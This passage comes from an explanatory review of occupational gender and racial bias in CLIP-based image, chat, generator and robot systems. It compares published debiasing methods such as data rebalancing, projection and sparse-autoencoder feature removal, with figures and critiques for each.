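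Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the associations originate in the vision encoder, partly because job names without pictures produced a different pattern. But they measured the scores inside the language model, after it had processed the image vectors. The comparison shows that the language model handles pictures and words differently, but not which component created the associations.

The pictures could also explain some of the "male" answers. If Gemini tends to draw faceless workers with masculine builds, "male" may be a reasonable guess. The answers were similar for real photographs of construction workers and nurses, so this explanation is less likely for those two jobs. The team did not repeat the test with real photographs of maids or hairdressers.

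#### An attempt to locate the bias

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find which layers of chat models matter most for gender bias. They asked a model whether a photograph showed, for example, a "female nurse", then asked again with the gender changed. While the model processed the second question, they partly replaced one layer's output with that layer's output from the first question, and measured how the answer changed.

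In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the last language layer accounted for about 65% of the effect of changing the gender in the question, and the reported image layers accounted for about 34% to 35%. The image figure is hard to interpret because LLaVA's image encoder processes the photograph without seeing the question. Its output should be the same for both versions of the question, so swapping one output for the other should change nothing.

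The measurements were also poor predictors of which layers would reduce bias when altered, with a correlation of only 0.33 in a separate test on six layers. Altering image layers had a large effect, while altering one of the most sensitive language layers had almost none. This method therefore can't yet show whether CLIP or the language model is responsible for a stereotype.

### Image generators

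Girrbach and colleagues cite evidence that Stable Diffusion inherits CLIP's biases about facial impressions. For jobs, *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 jobs and five prompt templates, for a total of 8,000 pictures. All four use at least one CLIP text encoder:

| Version | Text encoder | Men across all 20 jobs | Men among nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | 77.0% | 35% |
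| SD 2.1 | OpenCLIP | 77.3% | 41% |
| SDXL | OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP | 81.0% | 40% |
| SD 3 Medium | Both, plus the text-only model T5 | 70.1% | 42% |

Women's share of US workers averages about 50% across these jobs, so the generators show far too many men. For the ten jobs historically associated with women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. In three of the four versions, at least 71% of the social workers pictured were men, although 82% of US social workers are women.

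The generators link nurses to women much less strongly than CLIP's face searches do. Their overall tendency to depict men may offset part of that link, as in the chat models. Switching from OpenAI's text encoder to OpenCLIP's hardly changed the overall share of men, but other parts of the generator changed too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

The racial results don't fit the claim that prestige jobs are tied to white people. White people appeared in 59.1% of the pictures, with a higher share for jobs associated with women (62.0%) than for those associated with men (56.3%). Judges had the highest share, 68.8%, but receptionists were close behind at 66.8%. The classifier labelled only 0.7% of the people as Indian, whereas Indian faces led CLIP's searches for most kinds of doctor. The classifier's race labels, unlike its gender labels, were not checked by hand, so the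 racial figures are less certain.

The study also includes 100 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, whose text encoder OpenAI has not described publicly. For the same five jobs, 68.5% of its pictures showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions. This is weak evidence that GPT-image-1 is less biased, because it is based on only 20 pictures per job and a single template.

### A robot and a "doctor block"

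In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated robot arm controlled by CLIPort, a system that uses a frozen copy of CLIP to interpret commands. They placed two blocks on a table, each covered with a photograph from the Chicago Face Database, and gave commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Everyone pictured wore a grey shirt, and nothing in the photographs showed their jobs.

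Over 62 commands and 1.3 million trials, the robot packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. It packed White men and Asian men almost equally often, and Black women least often. The overall gap is not a job stereotype, because many of the commands had nothing to do with work.

To look for job stereotypes, the team divided the rate at which the robot chose each group by the rate for white men, then compared that ratio with the one for the command "pack the person block". The ratio fell for women of every group with "doctor" and rose for Black women and Latinas with "homemaker". The robot also chose Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor", but the paper doesn't mark that increase as statistically significant. Because the ratios are relative to white men, the drop for women with "doctor" could also mean that the robot chose white men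 more often.

The experiment shows that a stereotype can affect a physical action, at least in simulation. The robot acted in two-thirds of the trials, although the photographs gave no basis for choosing. The audit covers only one robot system, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from CLIP and how much from the robot's own training.

The paper also quotes OpenAI's original guidance for CLIP, which put every deployed use out of scope. OpenAI advised thorough testing even before using it for image search in a restricted setting.

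### How skewed pictures affect people

Experiments on people provide the best evidence that skewed pictures can change beliefs about jobs. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 423 Americans to search Google for images of jobs, text about jobs or unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated which gender they associated with each of 22 jobs, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

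On average, ratings in the image group were 0.06 further from neutral, in either direction, than those in either of the other groups. The difference was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. Searching for text had no detectable effect compared with the unrelated searches.

A test of unconscious associations gave weaker results. Participants in the image group showed more bias than those who did unrelated searches, but not significantly more than those in the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

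These effects come from Google Images, not from CLIP. For a related analysis, the team collected Google's results in August 2020, five months before OpenAI released CLIP. The experiment shows the effects that skewed search results can have, regardless of what causes the skew.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested pictures from Stable Diffusion. Participants repeatedly chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six people: a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Before seeing any generated pictures, they chose the white man 32% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

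Participants then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and afterwards chose white men significantly more often than before. Abstract patterns had no such effect. The study covers only one job and 100 people. It links a generator's output to a change in people's judgement, but doesn't show how much of the skew in the pictures came from CLIP's text encoder.

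### Is there evidence of harm in hiring?

Skewed search results and generated pictures are documented representational harms, and the experiments show that such pictures can influence beliefs, at least briefly. The evidence for harm in hiring is much more indirect. Marin-Llobet and colleagues list hiring tools among the systems that may reuse embeddings, but neither they nor Siddiqui and colleagues tested one.

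If developers trained a CLIP-based hiring tool on past hiring decisions, those decisions might affect its results more than CLIP's own occupational stereotypes. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier research on text models in which bias in the later training data had more influence than bias in the original model.

Pictures could also affect hiring indirectly, by shaping whom recruiters expect to see in a job or whether applicants think they would fit in. The belief experiments make this plausible, but they did not measure decisions about real applicants. Guilbeault and colleagues measured associations with jobs, and the Stable Diffusion study measured guesses about strangers' jobs.

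## Can the links be removed?

Researchers can weaken the links between jobs and gender, but no published method removes them completely. In the most direct comparison on job phrases, the best corrections cut the more common gender's share of the search results from about 70% to between 55% and 60%. The loss of accuracy ranges from almost none to several points, depending on the correction. Correcting for gender may also increase racial skew, and few studies check for this.

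### Rebalancing the training data

If "nurse" captions mostly accompany pictures of women, one remedy is to change the mix before training. *CLIP the Bias* describes an algorithm for this called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4:

1. Label each image-text pair for perceived gender and occupation, using the image and the text separately.
2. Choose a target share π for each gender.
3. Give each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, so that the weighted data match the target both overall and within every occupation.
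4. Sample the pairs according to their weights and train on the result.

Let s be 1 for a pair that shows a woman and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 for a pair about a given job. The weights then have to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\approx 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0$$

Suppose 69 of 100 "nurse" pairs show women and 31 show men, and the target is an equal split. Keeping all the men's pairs and giving each woman's pair a weight of 31/69, or 0.45, leaves about 31 of each. Across the whole dataset, the Google team discarded only about 10% of the pairs.

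To test the effect on jobs, the team trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples, one with balancing and one without. They gave each model random pairs of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, and had it choose which showed, for example, the nurse. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender. The gap fell from 38.8 points (about 69:31) to 29.9 (about 65:35) on FairFace, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a collection of everyday photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

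In CLIP models trained on less carefully filtered data, balancing improved classification but made image search worse. The team traced both effects to the balanced data having fewer pictures of people.

Much of the link between jobs and gender may survive because a model can learn it indirectly. It could link pilots to men because cockpits look like other machinery that often appears with men. The team therefore also balanced words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the models' general preference for men but made the correction for jobs less effective, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The balanced SigLIP model used the longer list of words, so balancing only the jobs might have worked better.

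The general preference for men depended heavily on the data used at the end of training, even when that was only the last 10%. But the job links changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so a short round of extra training leaves most of them in place.

Tschannen and colleagues filtered SigLIP 2's data with the same techniques and report a large reduction in the general preference for "men" over "women". The large version of the original SigLIP chose "men" for about 85% of random pictures, while SigLIP 2 of the same size did so for about 57%. Smaller SigLIP 2 models improved less. The new multilingual data can't explain the drop, because an earlier multilingual SigLIP was as skewed as the original.

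The paper gives no figure for the links between gender and jobs. The general preference is easier to remove, so its decline does not show that the links for nurses or engineers weakened as much.

### Training a correction for an existing model

Retraining CLIP from scratch is expensive, so Berg and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a few extra vectors to place in front of every text query. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the gender of the person in a photograph from CLIP's similarity scores. Training adjusts the extra vectors to make the adversary fail, while the usual matching loss keeps captions close to their pictures.

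This correction works better for character traits than for jobs. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports gender MaxSkew, which is 0 when gender shares are equal, among the top 1,000 FairFace photographs. The learned vectors lowered it from 0.229 to 0.123 for adjectives, but only from 0.337 to 0.299 for occupations. The method also made search less accurate. In a test on Flickr30K by Lian and colleagues, the right picture appeared in the top five 87.2% of the time, down from 91.0%.

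Another approach is to train on counterfactual pictures, which show the same scene with people of different races or genders. Howard and colleagues intended SocialCounterfactuals for this purpose as well as for testing. If all versions of a scene have the caption "a photo of a doctor", training does not reward the model for matching the caption more closely to the men. Generated pictures can also supply combinations that are rare in real collections, though the generator may add stereotypes of its own. *CLIP the Bias* found that job links fade slowly, so a small set of such pictures may not be enough to remove them.

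Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli's *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2025) first aligns the biases in the image and text embeddings, then trains a network with counterfactual text to remove them from both. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on CLIP's ViT-B/16 in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*. Gender MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.218 to 0.080, while ImageNet accuracy dropped only from 68.3% to 68.1%. But on FACET's photographs of people at work, the skew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. A correction learned from cropped faces may therefore do little for full scenes. Han and colleagues did not report results for job queries separately.

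### Projecting out a gender direction

The simplest correction needs no training. A researcher embeds phrases that differ only in gender, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and takes the difference between them as the gender direction. If $g$ is that direction scaled to length one, the corrected embedding of a phrase $t$ is

$$t'=t-(t\cdot g)\,g$$

which the researcher then rescales to length one.

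In a simplified space with two dimensions, the horizontal axis is gender and the vertical axis is everything else. "Nurse" lies at (0.6, 0.8), a photograph of a woman at (0.28, 0.96) and a photograph of a man at (−0.28, 0.96). The word's similarity is 0.94 to the woman's photograph and 0.60 to the man's. Projecting out gender moves "nurse" to (0, 0.8), and rescaling it to length 1 moves it to (0, 1). Its similarity to both photographs is then 0.96.

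The same operation also removes gender from words whose meaning depends on it. "Mother" at (0.96, 0.28) and "father" at (−0.96, 0.28) would both end up at (0, 1). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and would keep other differences between the two words, but the problem still occurs. Lian and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts that specified a gender, such as "a photo of a male dentist". On the five prompts they checked by hand, the unaltered system drew the right gender 75.4% of the time, but after projection this fell to 53.4%, barely better than chance.

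*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version of projection for CLIP. In An and colleagues' comparison, it increased the skew for occupations from 0.337 to 0.374, although it reduced the skew for adjectives. One possible reason for the increase is that the gender direction comes from phrases, while photographs of men and women may differ along other directions too. Lian and colleagues add that, besides gender, this version removes everything else that "male doctor" and "female doctor" span, including part of the meaning of "doctor". In Han and colleagues' tests, it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 65.1%.

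#### Removing only part of the gender component

Lian and colleagues took a more cautious approach in the closed-form method they published in March 2026. A language model rewrites each query in several ways for each gender, such as "a male doctor" and "a masculine doctor". The method then averages the embeddings for each gender and uses the difference between the averages as the gender direction.

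A formula then decides how much of the gender component to keep. Write $e_\parallel$ for the gender part of the original embedding $e$, $e_\perp$ for the rest, $u$ for the corrected embedding and $\alpha$ for the size of its gender part. The method chooses $\alpha$ so that

$$\frac{\alpha}{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}=\frac{1-u\cdot e}{1-\lVert e_\perp\rVert}$$

The left side is the fraction of the gender component that remains. The right side is the change to the embedding, as a fraction of the change full projection would cause. For "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8), both sides equal 0.40, and the phrase moves to (0.24, 0.97). The method treats photographs the same way, so the difference between the woman's and man's similarities to "nurse" falls from 0.34 to 0.05. The woman's photograph still ranks first, but in a large gallery such a small difference would matter less than other differences between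 photographs.

The method preserves accuracy well but only slightly narrows the gap between men and women in job classification. On 18 FACET classes, the average gap fell from 8.9 to 8.3 points, and the gap in the worst class fell from 49.8 to 47.5. The overall classification score hardly changed. Lian and colleagues kept only classes with at least 1,000 examples, which excluded doctors and nurses. In the Flickr30K search test, which did not focus on jobs, MaxSkew fell from 0.203 to 0.118, while top-five recall fell only from 91.0% to 90.4%.

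The results for image generation are better. Across 34 occupations, the majority gender's average share of Stable Diffusion's pictures fell from about 84% to 78%, as measured by an automatic classifier. For the five most skewed occupations, including doctor and CEO, human annotators found a drop from about 91% to 70%. The system still drew the requested gender in 74.6% of the hand-checked pictures whose prompts specified one.

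### Switching off gender features

An and colleagues' method, DebiasLens, appeared in February 2026. It looks for the features inside an encoder that respond to gender:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each embedding as a small number of active features, on faces or captions without gender labels.
2. Use labelled examples to find features that are active for at least 90% of one gender's examples but not for the other's.
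3. Set the strongest such feature for each gender to zero and rebuild the embedding.
4. Mix 60% of the rebuilt embedding with 40% of the original.

The team tested it on 41 occupations with CLIP's ViT-B/16, alongside several earlier methods. The last column shows the share of the larger gender that each score would imply for a single job:

| Correction | Gender MaxSkew for jobs | Implied share |
|---|---|---|
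| None | 0.337 | 70% |
| Projection | 0.374 | 73% |
| Learned vectors (Berg and colleagues) | 0.299 | 67% |
| DebiasLens, image encoder | 0.215 | 62% |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 0.162 | 59% |
| SANER | 0.145 | 58% |
| Bend-VLM | 0.102 | 55% |

Applying DebiasLens to the text encoder halves the skew, but two older methods, SANER and Bend-VLM, do better on jobs. SANER trains a small extra layer to neutralise only phrases that don't mention gender, and Bend-VLM tailors its correction to each query. Correcting both encoders with DebiasLens gave a skew of 0.194, worse than correcting the text encoder alone. With the larger ViT-L/14, correcting the image encoder worked better, so the best choice of encoder depends on the model.

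The loss in accuracy looks small. On a test with ten easy image categories, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.5% for the text version and from 99.5% to 97.5% for the image version. A harder test might show a larger loss. Using the rebuilt embeddings without mixing in the originals cut accuracy to 87.8% for the text version and 59.1% for the image version.

For the image encoder, the improvement probably doesn't come from switching off the gender features. Doing so left a gender skew of 0.139, while switching off random features left 0.141. Most of the benefit may therefore come from rebuilding the embeddings, which blurs many details at once.

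### Correcting only some queries

Han and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, tries to avoid unnecessary damage by deciding for each query whether to apply a correction. It finds the picture that best matches the query and checks how well that picture also matches phrases such as "a photo of a male person". If the picture's similarity to the query is less than 0.02 above its average similarity to those phrases, the method applies the correction. It adjusts the text encoder in ten small steps, rewarding good matches and penalising pictures from whichever group is overrepresented, then restores the original encoder before the next query.

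On FairFace, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.218 to 0.082, about the same as with joint correction of both encoders. On FACET, it fell from 0.478 to 0.114, far lower than with the other methods. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.3%, mainly because a larger CLIP model supplied the rewards. With a reward model of the same size, it reached only 68.7%. A corrected query took 467 milliseconds instead of 4.5, which could be a problem for a busy search engine.

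The switch may be less selective than its name suggests. It turned on for 99.9% of queries on one face collection and 0.1% of those on ImageNet, so it may only distinguish pictures of people from pictures of objects. These tests don't show whether it distinguishes "nurse" from "mother". When queries did specify a gender, the share of top-ten results that matched it fell only from 69.2% to 67.2%. As with joint correction, the paper gives no separate results for jobs.

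### Less gender skew, more racial skew

Hamidieh and colleagues provide the main warning against correcting one kind of bias at a time. Of the four models they tested, DebiasCLIP, which uses the learned vectors of Berg and colleagues, had the least gender skew but the most racial skew.

In DebiasCLIP, the gap between men and women shrank mainly for white people, especially for "ambitious" and "rich". East Asian faces were closer to these words than white faces were in OpenAI's uncorrected model, but DebiasCLIP moved white faces much closer to them and Southeast Asian faces further away. The link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern men also grew stronger. Hamidieh and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, because a model that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another.

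Part of such an effect could be arithmetic. Suppose two racial groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in their similarity to a phrase, and gender accounts for a quarter of the total variance. Removing gender reduces the standard deviation, so the same racial difference becomes 0.35 standard deviations. This would slightly increase existing racial differences, but it would not shift "ambitious" from Asian faces towards white ones.

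However, the comparison is flawed because DebiasCLIP uses the ViT-B/16 encoder, while the uncorrected OpenAI model used ViT-B/32. These encoders can give very different results even without correction, as they did for "dermatologist", so some of the racial change may come from the encoder. Testing an uncorrected ViT-B/16 would show whether it does.

DebiasLens is the only one of the three 2026 methods with a published test of how correcting for gender alone affects racial skew. Average racial skew fell by 1.3%, so the problem did not recur on that measure. But an average can't show whether white faces moved closer to "ambitious" or "CEO" while other words became more balanced.

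Han and colleagues corrected gender and race together, which is a different test from correcting gender alone. On UTKFace, another face collection, gender skew fell from 0.114 to 0.072 and racial skew from 0.575 to 0.381. Correcting each separately reduced them further, to 0.051 and 0.150. Lian and colleagues also corrected for combinations of gender and skin tone, but did not check race after correcting for gender alone. None of the three teams published the racial make-up of the results for individual jobs before and after correction.

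### What should a corrected model return?

Most of these methods aim for equal shares of each group or measure success against them. One objection is that equal shares misrepresent the real workforce. Han and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares may be the wrong target for some tasks, and *CLIP the Bias* does not set a target because the right one depends on context.

The best gender mix for image search results depends on what the images are for. Someone illustrating a report on today's nurses may want the mix to match the workforce, while a careers website may want to show that anyone can do the job. Few of the methods let users choose the mix for each job. Full projection tries to make gender irrelevant to the ranking, so at best the results have the same mix as the image collection. M4 accepts any target share, but its conditions require the same share for every occupation, so it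 can't match the US workforce, where women are 87% of nurses and 5% of firefighters.

A tool that makes decisions about people needs a different standard. Suppose 87 women and 13 men with equal qualifications apply for 20 nursing interviews. Choosing ten women and ten men would give each man a 77% chance of an interview and each woman an 11% chance. A tool that ignored gender would choose about 17 women and three men, matching the mix of applicants without a gender target. Using workforce shares as the target would also favour one gender whenever the mix of applicants differed from the workforce.

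A more suitable test for such tools is whether the model recognises equally qualified men and women equally often. Lian and colleagues' FACET test comes close to this by measuring whether the model identifies the same job equally well for both genders. Their correction achieved the least on this test.
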